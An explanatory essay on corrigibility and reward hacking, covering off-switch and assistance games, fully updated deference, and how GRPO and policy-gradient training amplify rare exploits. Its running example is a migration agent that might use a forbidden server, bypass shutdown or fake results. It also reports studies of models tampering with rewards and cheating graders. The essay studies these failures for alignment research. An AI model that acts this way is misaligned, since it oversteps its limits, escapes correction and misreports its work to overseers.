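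## What if the agent reads a restriction as evidence of what its designers want?

A pessimistic agent still ignores harm that its utility function leaves out. Designers might avoid this by building an agent that maximizes the designers' utility but is unsure what that is. The agent would infer it from what they say and do, including the restrictions they impose. It would still be a maximizer, but its utility function might fully count what the restriction protects, contrary to the argument's second premise.

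Suppose the migration agent reads restrictions this way. Before it gets any instructions, it thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that using the reserved server would do harm of size 1, equal to the value of a finished migration. The expected harm is 0.0001 and the gain from using the server is 0.001, so the agent would use it. Then the operators tell it not to. The agent believes they would certainly forbid it if the harm were real, and would forbid it 1 per cent of the time otherwise, perhaps out of habit. By Bayes' rule, the instruction multiplies the odds of harm by 100. The agent's credence (its degree of belief) in the harm rises to about 1 per cent. The expected harm is now about ten times the gain, so the agent complies.

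Any credence above 0.1 per cent in a harm worth 1 would have been enough to deter the agent. For a harm worth 1,000, one just above one in a million would be enough. But on the night when the agent's own machine is failing and the gain is 0.5, it would need to be more than 50 per cent sure of a harm worth 1. Reading rules as evidence therefore works best when the gain is small, as does the small weight on compliance discussed earlier. But an agent that reads rules as evidence works out the weight for itself and applies it to any action that might do the same harm, such as submitting the job through the shared scheduler.

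### A game in which only the human knows the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring people's goals from their behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) saw two problems with having a robot watch people and adopt their goals. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning would learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to bring them coffee. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't teach the robot very well.

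Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, θ (theta), that only the human can see. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and learns more from the human's actions. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot a reason to learn. Researchers also call this kind of game an assistance game.

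In one example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that inferred only that she prefers staples would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 but can show the robot that she values them almost equally. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

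### Why an uncertain agent would keep its off-switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same approach to study shutdown. A robot is considering an action but does not know the action's utility U for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

Acting at once has an expected utility of E[U], and switching off has a utility of 0. A rational human lets the robot act only if U is at least 0, so waiting has an expected utility of E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Taking averages gives

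E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, even if the robot is almost sure that the human would approve.

The same reasoning applies if the migration agent can ask the operators for permission. The table gives each option's expected utility relative to compliance, in units where a 1 per cent credence in harm is worth 1.

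| Night | Comply | Use the server without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (g = 0.001) | 0 | −0.009 | 0.001 |
| Agent's own machine is failing (g = 0.5) | 0 | 0.49 | 0.495 |

A maximizer will ask even when the expected benefit of asking is tiny, as long as the loss from asking is smaller. If waiting for an answer on the second night lowered expected utility by more than 0.005, the agent would use the server without asking.

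The human's decision also has to depend on U. If the off-switch worked at random, waiting would give the robot some chance of acting and some chance of being off, which can't be better than choosing whichever of the two is better.

Real people fall somewhere between perfect judgment and lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off-switch. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the advantage of waiting is

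Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the robot act, and π′ is how fast π rises with U. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger if the robot is less certain and the human's decisions track U more closely. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random, and it grows with the size of the expected gain or loss.

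Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### Reading the stated goal as evidence

The goal designers write down is also evidence of what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward function does not mention lava. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

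Their robot instead asks which true goals could have led Alice to write that function for the places she had in mind. It assumes that

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward would produce in those places, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward. Since Alice had only places without lava in mind, a goal that penalizes lava fits her choice as well as one that doesn't.

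The migration agent therefore need not treat an omission as permission. If engineers tested it on a network with no reserved servers, their failure to mention such servers is hardly evidence that using them is fine. The agent might avoid a reserved server even without an explicit rule.

But uncertainty alone may not be enough. If the robot thought lava was equally likely to be good or bad by the same amount, the expected value of crossing it would be zero, and a maximizer would cross it to save a second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined their method with risk-averse planning, using approximations because the exact calculation is intractable. In a simple grid world, the robot avoided lava, even in a version where Alice had not built a lava detector.

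### Learning a wider rule from patches

Stuart Armstrong proposed that an AI could treat a series of patches as examples of a wider rule. His example is a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. If its owner forbids breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, and so on through every colour. A robot that generalised from these patches might infer that it should not break any vases.

Patches can make things worse if the agent doesn't read them as evidence of what its designers want. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame and found that damaged warships could swap places with fuel tenders behind the lines. The organizers changed the rules, and Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new tricks, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

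Armstrong hoped that an AI given enough patches could infer restrictions that look very different from the patches, such as a rule against imprisoning children. He left open whether this would work, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead. An AI that prefers simple explanations will probably learn the right rule when it is simpler than the wrong one, as "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule that lists vase colours. But if people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest explanation of the rewards.

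The migration agent has the same problem. If the operators have also complained about jobs on a colleague's laptop and in another team's queue, the agent might learn not to take capacity that others rely on, or it might equally learn not to do anything the operators will notice. Both rules fit the complaints, but only the first would stop it from secretly using the shared scheduler.

### What happens when the agent has learned enough?

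Yudkowsky mainly objects that the agent's uncertainty will not last. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely and believes that people know which one is right. It starts to optimize the first, then sees its programmers approaching the off-switch and concludes that the right one must be the second or the third.

Suppose a compromise between those two functions would score 40 by either one, while people left to themselves would score 60 by whichever is right. Shutting down is then better than compromising, even if people are much worse at optimizing than the AI. But a maximizer would instead avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then optimize that one for a score of 95.

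Designers can't fix the problem by making the AI unable to learn. The AI defers because it believes that people's actions depend on the right utility function, which would let it learn from watching them. An AI that could no longer learn would average the utility functions it still considered possible and act as if it had a single fixed goal. And an AI that can predict what it will eventually conclude has a reason to resist shutdown now.

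Soares and colleagues raised a related objection in 2015. They imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximize everyone's internal satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist being turned off because that would stop it from drugging them. The agent is uncertain about the details of its goal but not about the part the programmers got wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) makes the same point with an AI determined to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but unsure what that colour is.

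Defenders of assistance games reply that if the AI considers the true utility function possible and learns correctly, it will resist shutdown only when staying on is actually better for people. On this view, the problem is a bad prior or bad learning, not uncertainty itself. Arbital's article accepts that a good enough prior would largely solve the alignment problem. But Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to write one, and designers want an off-switch in case they have made a mistake. Uncertainty may still be a useful safeguard while the agent has a lot left to learn.

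The migration agent could lose this safeguard quickly. If it found evidence 20 times as likely if the server was safe to use than if it was not, its credence in the harm would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. The expected harm would then be 0.0005, and an agent that could not ask would use the server for a gain of 0.001. The operators might not mind if the evidence is sound, but they lose the protection they wanted if the agent has misunderstood what the rule is for.

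Arbital also notes that a small difference between an AI's goal and its designers' goal may not lead to conflict. For instance, the same outcome might be best under both goals, or the AI might expect to lose more by fighting than by accepting what people would do. In the second case, the expected gain from fighting is negative, so even a fully updated maximizer would cooperate.

### An error that no instruction can correct

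Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers an agent whose programmers may have made a mistake in its model of human rewards. The agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, a sign error makes the agent calculate 2 + 52θ instead, and the risky action then looks better to it whatever θ is.

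The human can't correct the faulty agent by revealing θ. In 5 per cent of games, the agent has the error and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. That contributes −2.5 to the average result, and the other games can't make up for it because the human never wins more than 2. An off-switch doesn't help if the faulty agent can decide whether to obey it.

Hard-wiring the agent to obey the switch helps, and lets the human expect 0.9, but the agent might then avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey shows that, under a simple form of utility indifference, the agent lets people shut it down if bypassing the switch involves a small loss, but bypasses the switch if doing so offers a small gain, perhaps because the agent can reuse the switch's hardware.

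Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed making the agent obey for a trial period, then letting it use its own judgment only if its model had predicted people's orders accurately. Carey replies that an agent that mistakes one action for another could pass this test. If it confused shutting down with another action, it might ignore every later order to shut down.

Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, and an agent with a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks an assistance game could include such a module. The incentive would still have to outweigh whatever the agent could gain by removing the module.

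*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more broadly that, for an agent that maximizes a single stream of rewards, no reward function can meet all of the 2015 paper's criteria across a class of environments where, among other things, the agent can replace its future rewards with a high constant. The paper instead gives safety its own rewards and ranks them above the reward for the task, much as Barrington ranks duties above expected value. The result does not directly cover an agent that cares about people's actual welfare, since changing the reward signal would not change their welfare. It does apply if the designers end up making the reward signal the agent's goal.

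### People who give the wrong answer

The philosopher Sven Neth questions whether even an agent without such errors would defer. His 2025 paper *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* gives the example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's utility for Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her first has an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

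That advantage of 0.5 is easy to lose. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because she is lying or deceiving herself, asking is worth

0.9 · (1 − ε) · 45 − 0.1 · ε · 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Rob does better by booking without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. However small ε is, Rob will book without asking if it is confident enough that Alice will like the hotel.

Rob could also ask and then ignore the answer. I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers a maximizer's expected utility. But to defer, Rob has to give up the option of overruling Alice, and the theorem does not cover giving up options.

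On an ordinary night, the migration agent stops asking the operators and complies with the restriction if it expects more than about 9 per cent of their answers to be wrong. When its own machine is failing, it stops asking at an expected error rate of about 1 per cent and uses the server.

Neth adds that some agents might not want information. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence because it could mislead them, so the pessimism discussed earlier might make an agent less willing to ask. An agent might also doubt that it would interpret the answer correctly, since exact Bayesian reasoning is often intractable.

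One reply is that an agent should sometimes overrule people who are probably mistaken. Neth agrees that this can be rational if the agent has a sensible prior, but points out that specifying such a prior may be as hard as specifying a correct reward function, which is the task assistance games were meant to spare designers.

### What the agent can see and the human cannot

The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI has code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and only the AI knows which one the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

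| Computer's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks without describing the code, the person should approve only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best policy is for the AI to run old code without asking and ask only about new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Even though the AI shares the person's goal exactly and the person is perfectly rational, the AI does better by sometimes bypassing the off-switch.

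If the AI could report which code it had, the person could make the right decision every time, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything the AI knows or the AI can communicate everything it has observed. But giving the person more, but not all, of the AI's information, or letting the AI send only a limited message, can make the best policy less deferential.

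The migration agent should therefore explain its plan to the operators as well as ask for permission. Explaining the plan may be easy when it involves one server, but much harder when the agent knows far more than the operators can check.

### Assistance games in practice

Until recently, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a faster method and applied it to a cooking task. A human who wanted a particular recipe sometimes did best by waiting, because picking an ingredient could confuse the robot.

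In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game *Minecraft*. The assistant does not know which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the player wants. It uses a neural network to predict the player's actions and rewards, then searches for helpful moves.

A standard reinforcement-learning method did badly at this task. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. With AssistanceZero, a simulated player needed 158 building actions instead of 200 and finished 80 per cent of the house instead of 71. The assistant built 27 per cent of the house. In a separate study, real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

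The assistant also learned from corrections. Once, it built the walls too high, and the player broke a single block. The assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks, much as Armstrong hoped an AI would infer a wider rule from a patch.

The game is an easier setting than the one the migration agent would face. Its houses come from the same collection used in training, so the assistant starts with a good idea of what players might want. The assistant can only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, and it has no off-switch to disable. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to extend the method to language models and programming assistants, where a mistaken prior could matter much more.

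## Does training teach a system exploits that pay only slightly more?

The agents discussed so far calculate which option is best. A language model may never do that, but it could still learn to break rules for tiny gains if training reinforces any behaviour that scores slightly higher. In this section, g is the average training reward for breaking the rule minus the average for complying.

### How policy-gradient training works

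In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model. Policy-gradient methods, which developers often use for language models, work like this:

1. The model attempts the task several times, choosing partly at random.
2. The algorithm calculates each attempt's "advantage", which is its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of all the attempts.
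3. The algorithm changes the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

The change in the parameters after an attempt a is

η · A(a) · ∇ ln π(a),

where η (eta) is the learning rate, A(a) is the advantage, and ∇ ln π(a) is the direction in which the parameters have to move to raise the log-probability of a fastest.

The baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard proof. If we weight each attempt's direction by the attempt's probability, the directions add up to zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1. Subtracting the same number from every reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged.

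The average update moves the policy towards higher expected reward, so training resembles a maximizer in one respect. But a maximizer compares all the options it can think of, while a policy-gradient algorithm learns only from what the model does.

### Finding the exploit

Training cannot reinforce an exploit that the model never tries, no matter how much reward the exploit would earn. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that a model gets no reward to learn from if it cannot produce a single correct answer to a question.

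Suppose that before training, the migration agent uses the reserved server once in a million attempts. The chance that it does so at least once in a million attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

In 10,000 attempts the chance is only 1 per cent. It is the same whether the gain is 0.001 or 0.5.

Trying the server once teaches the agent very little if the grader only records whether the migration finished. An attempt that uses the server succeeds 991 times in 1,000 and a compliant attempt 990 times, so nearly every attempt of either kind gets a reward of 1. After n attempts of each kind, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

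√((0.991 × 0.009 + 0.990 × 0.010) / n).

The standard error of the difference falls to 0.001, the size of the true difference, after nearly 20,000 attempts of each kind. Even then, the compliant plan would have the better record about 16 per cent of the time. An agent that uses the server once in a million attempts would need almost 20 billion attempts to collect that much evidence. When its own machine is failing and the gain is 0.5, one attempt of each kind is enough by the same standard.

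The algorithm makes a small update to the model after every batch of attempts, whether or not the difference in reward is statistically significant. These updates favour the better option on average, but with a gain this small, chance can push the policy in the wrong direction for a long time.

### How fast a small gain spreads

Learning can be slow even without noise. Suppose the agent has only two options, the reserved server and its own machine, and chooses between them using a softmax policy with a temperature of 1 and one adjustable score for each option. If p is the probability that it uses the server, its expected reward is the reward for complying plus p · g.

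Raising the server's score increases p at a rate of p(1 − p), so it increases expected reward at a rate of p(1 − p)g. Raising the other option's score lowers expected reward at the same rate. The logarithm of the odds of using the server is the difference between the two scores. With a learning rate of 1, each step therefore increases the log-odds by

2p(1 − p)g.

If p is one in a million and g is 0.001, the increase is two billionths. The increase grows with p, but the agent spends nearly all its time near the starting probability, p₀. Reaching even odds takes about 1/(2 · g · p₀) steps, or 500 million in this case.

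Natural policy gradient removes most of this delay. It scales each update by how much the agent's behaviour changes, rather than how far the parameters move. The result does not depend on how engineers set up the parameters, so we can treat the log-odds as a single parameter. Expected reward then rises with the log-odds at a rate of p(1 − p)g. The method divides this rate by p(1 − p), which measures how sensitive the policy is to the log-odds, so the log-odds grow by g at every step, however rare the exploit is. Starting from one in a million, the agent reaches even odds after 13.8/0.001, or about 14,000 steps.

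After t steps of this method, the odds of using the server are exp(g · t) times what they were at the start. The resulting policy is also the best one under a KL penalty with β = 1/t, so training for longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) studies bandits, which are tasks where the agent makes a single choice and gets a reward. It proves that, in the very long run, the ordinary method picks the option with the highest average reward, no matter how small that option's lead, even when the method learns from random attempts. After t steps, the policy's average shortfall is at most C/t, where C is a constant.

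But C can be very large. In bad cases, the agent makes little progress for a period inversely proportional to the best option's starting probability. The proof also uses a learning rate proportional to the square of the best option's lead over the next best. With two options, rewards no larger than 1 and a lead of 0.001, that rate is about nine billionths. Developers use much higher rates and stop training much sooner, so they can't use the theorem to predict whether an agent will find a gain of 0.001 in a particular training run.

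Other options can also delay learning the best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) simulates an agent with three options, one of which starts with a probability of 94 per cent. When the best option starts at 5 per cent and the third at 1 per cent, the agent is close to the best policy after 100 steps. When those two probabilities are swapped, the best option becomes less likely at first. This can happen because a more common option that is better than average gains probability while a rarer, even better option loses it. The migration agent might likewise learn a good compliant plan before it learns to use the server, which would leave less to gain from breaking the rule.

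### An algorithm that ignores the size of the gain

Some training algorithms rescale rewards in a way that makes small gains count as much as large ones. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers first used for mathematical reasoning, has the model attempt each task several times and gives attempt i the advantage

(Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

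Suppose a group has eight attempts. Seven get the same reward, and one uses an exploit and gets g more. The exploit's reward is 7g/8 above the mean, and the standard deviation is g√7/8. Its advantage is the first divided by the second, which is √7, or about 2.65. Because g cancels out, the advantage is the same whether g is 0.001 or 1.

This affects how fast the exploit spreads. With a learning rate of 1, a group containing one exploit raises the exploit's log-odds by 2 × 2.65/8, or about 0.66. If the exploit's probability is one in a million, about eight groups in a million contain it. The table shows how many steps it takes for that probability to rise from one in a million to one half if every step follows the average update.

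| Gain | Ordinary policy gradient | Natural policy gradient | GRPO with one group of eight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 million | 14,000 | 190,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 million | 28 | 190,000 |

GRPO doesn't make the exploit easier to find. But once the agent has found it, the size of the gain makes no more difference under GRPO than it does under the arg-max rule.

Liu and colleagues criticized dividing by the standard deviation for a different reason. It gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, because the rewards for those questions hardly vary. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the example of a group of eight attempts in which one gets a different reward from the other seven. That attempt has an advantage of magnitude 2.65, while every attempt in an evenly split group has an advantage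 of magnitude 1. The guide describes the evenly split group as more informative.

Their repaired version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out the division. For a gain of g, the exploit's advantage is then 7g/8, which is 0.000875 when the gain is 0.001 and 0.875 when it is 1. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), leaving out the division is the same, up to a constant factor, as comparing each attempt with the average of the others in its group.

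Liu and colleagues also stopped dividing by the length of each answer, which had penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. When they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics questions, its wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO. The formula implies that their repair would slow the spread of a small-gain exploit, but they did not study exploits, so their experiments did not test this.

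GRPO cancels the gain only if the rewards in the group are otherwise equal. With pass-or-fail rewards, the migration agent will pass all eight attempts about 92 per cent of the time, and every advantage will then be zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes very large groups, where training in effect maximizes 2 · arcsin(√s) instead of s, the share of attempts that pass. The slope of this function is 1/√(s(1 − s)), which is about 10 when s is 0.99 and 2 when s is 0.5. A gain of 0.001 therefore counts about five times as much on a task that the model passes 99 per cent of the time as on one that it passes half the time. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the noise as much as the gain, so telling the two options apart still takes nearly 20,000 attempts of each kind.

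Other noise in the rewards has a similar effect. Suppose an AI judge grades each migration, and its scores for equally good work vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the exploit gains 0.001, its advantage averages about 0.02 and varies by about 1 from group to group. If it gains 0.5, its advantage still averages about 2.5. Engineers can get part of this protection by setting a minimum for the standard deviation used to normalize rewards. With a minimum of 0.01 and no noise, a gain of 0.001 produces an advantage of about 0.09 instead of 2.65.

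A small gain from an exploit is most dangerous when the grader measures it exactly, as a grader might if it rewarded a program for running slightly faster.

### Does a trained system pursue reward?

Training might reinforce an exploit without producing an agent that looks for exploits. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people confuse these two outcomes. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, rather than specifying what the agent should value.

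His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. The button strengthens the robot's habits of recognizing trash, picking it up and throwing it away. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because its training never reinforced thoughts about the button. Pressing it might even make the robot stop putting trash away, and its existing habits would steer it away from that.

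Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent of this kind, assigned to migrate a database, would rather fake a record of a successful migration and get the reward than move the database and get none.

Turner disputes the objection that training should eventually produce agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for passing on genes without making that people's main goal. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that comes with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one, training selects just as strongly for agents that seek red objects.

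Turner also doubts that convergence theorems apply to realistic agents. These theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the best policy under certain conditions, which in practice require the agent to try everything. If they applied to people, he argues, anyone who would find drugs extremely rewarding would inevitably take them. But people can avoid trying drugs, and an AI that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. For the same reason, a migration agent that never uses the reserved server may never learn that using it brings more reward.

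According to the LessWrong post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected to the essay on the grounds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay is about "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which do not plan with a model of the environment. An agent that plans, and scores its plans by predicted reward, could discover the server's advantage before using the server. That agent would be much closer to the maximizer in the original argument.

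Language models complicate Turner's argument because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. He wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how this would change the outcome. Researchers at OpenAI have since reported that several frontier models, at intermediate stages of training, reason explicitly about what the grader is meant to reward. Training could reinforce such reasoning whenever it raises the score. OpenAI's definition of "reward-seeking" includes models that pursue the grader's approval either for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

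In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training contains many exploits. They trained a model about as large as Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's production environments (automatically graded training tasks) that they knew to be vulnerable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run without Anthropic's usual effort to prevent reward hacking.

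The model learned to exploit the graders. In later tests, it was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly. But it appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sought reward beyond its current task. They call it a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", where an episode is one attempt at a task.

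This result counts against Turner's expectation that reward would not become a trained agent's main goal, although Qi and colleagues chose their environments because the environments contained exploits. It also makes his distinction more important for designers. Removing the migration agent's access to the server should end the problem if the agent has only learned a habit of using that server, but if it has learned to pursue the grader's approval, it may look for another exploit.

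### What training experiments have found

Experiments on reward hacking show that whether a model learns an exploit depends heavily on whether it tries the exploit early on. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight language models on tasks with an imperfect reward, and only two learned to exploit it. *Countdown-Code* then fine-tuned models on examples that included some reward hacking before starting reinforcement learning. These models still almost never hacked at the start, but they learned to within 100 steps. In two of them, the hacking rate peaked between 80 and 90 per cent during training and was above 96 per cent in a final test. For datasets of the same size, raising the share of examples that contained hacking changed both when the models' behaviour shifted and the level it reached.

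In *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers at the group EleutherAI describe trying to produce reward hacking by training Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on programming tasks with exploitable graders. They tried many versions of reinforcement learning, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly told them to look for exploits.

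An exploit also has to work before training can reinforce it. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models learning to program first tried to cheat and failed, then went back to solving problems honestly, and later cheated successfully. Someone who checked the models during the honest phase might have concluded that training had removed the cheating.

In the largest of these studies, *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) carried out 325 GRPO training runs on programming problems, using two Qwen3 models and more than 19 million attempts. They recorded when each run reached "onset", the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

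A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. The order of the problems and the learning rate also affected the timing, and runs with identical settings could reach onset at different times. Onset came earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the greater chance of discovering a hack. For example, if one attempt in a thousand is a hack, the chance of finding at least one is 1.6 per cent in 16 attempts and 6.2 per cent in 64.

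Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from a few small training runs and predicts when other runs will reach onset. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11 per cent on average, compared with 24 per cent for an estimate from five real runs with the same settings. They used it to choose four new orderings of the problems. Runs with these orderings reached onset 97 per cent later on average than runs with four more ordinary ones. The exploit was available throughout, so changing the order delayed hacking without removing the incentive.

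The gains in this study were often large. A program earned half a point if it compiled and three more points if it passed either the real tests or a weaker check that the model could exploit. An exploit that always worked would gain a model 1.5 points on a problem it could solve honestly half the time, but only 0.03 points on one it could solve 99 per cent of the time. Deng and colleagues found that starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orderings. They suggest this is because the hard problems are left for later, when there are few correct solutions to compete with the hacks.

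Frontier models provide less direct evidence. METR, an AI evaluation organization, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating may have been more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function.

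A model gets no reward during an evaluation, so these numbers do not measure what training reinforced. METR treats the behaviour as a sign that o3 learned to cheat for reward in training and then did the same on similar tasks. The payoffs were again large, since many of the exploits would have produced impossibly high scores.

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who had access to the training itself, reported that reward hacking in production training had led to other kinds of misalignment. Deng and colleagues cite their paper among those in which a model discovers hacks that are rare at first and training quickly amplifies them. In a 2026 follow-up, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found some of the same effect outside a company's production training.

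These experiments show that training can make a rare exploit common when its reward is large, though it sometimes fails to even then. None of them isolates an exploit that earns only 0.001 more reward than honest work. A gain that small should be harder to learn, unless an algorithm such as GRPO magnifies it and there is little noise.

But a system may be able to act on small gains without learning from them. The calculations above treat each choice separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks. Deng and colleagues' simulator predicted the onset of hacking well partly because it let hacks on one problem make hacks on others more likely. The problems it identified as most influential were not simply those on which the model hacked most often.

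Suppose the migration agent's own machine fails on one training night in ten, and the agent does not learn to treat those nights differently. Using the reserved server then gains 0.5 on the night the machine fails and 0.001 on each of the other nine, an average of about 0.05 per night. That is about 50 times the gain on an ordinary night, so training will reinforce the habit correspondingly faster. The agent would then use the server on ordinary nights too, and might keep doing so even when compliance scored slightly higher.

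Developers could prevent this by finding and fixing the tasks in which breaking a rule earns a high reward. Anthropic was still removing environments with such tasks in 2026 after its models had been involved in cybersecurity incidents. It reports that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

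## Will advanced AI systems behave like maximizers?

Training can teach a model to break rules without turning it into an agent that compares the expected utility of every option. Some AI safety researchers still expect advanced systems to behave like maximizers, whatever goes on inside them. Their main reason, known as the coherence argument, is that an agent which does not act as if it maximizes expected utility will accept trades that are certain to leave it worse off, and a very capable agent would not do this.

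### A money pump

Omohundro gave an early version of the argument, and Yudkowsky developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019). The standard illustration is a "money pump", a series of trades that each look good to an agent but together guarantee it a loss. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that seems to prefer bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots. It will pay a penny to exchange any item for one it prefers.

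1. The agent starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana.
2. It pays a penny to swap the banana for a carrot.
3. It pays a penny to swap the carrot for an apple.

The agent now has an apple again but three pence less. The migration agent could lose out in a similar way without a trader. If it had circular preferences between three servers, and each switch lowered its chance of finishing by 0.001, one full cycle would reduce that chance from 0.990 to 0.987.

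Circular preferences violate transitivity, one of four conditions in a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent's choices fit the maximization of some expected utility if and only if its preferences meet all four. Transitivity and completeness (no pair of options that the agent cannot rank) also appear in Thornley's shutdown theorems. The other two are:

- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
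- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when that chance is low enough.

The coherence argument works only if an agent that violates any of the four conditions can be money-pumped. An agent that can't be money-pumped would then meet all four and behave like a maximizer.

### Violations that need not lead to a sure loss

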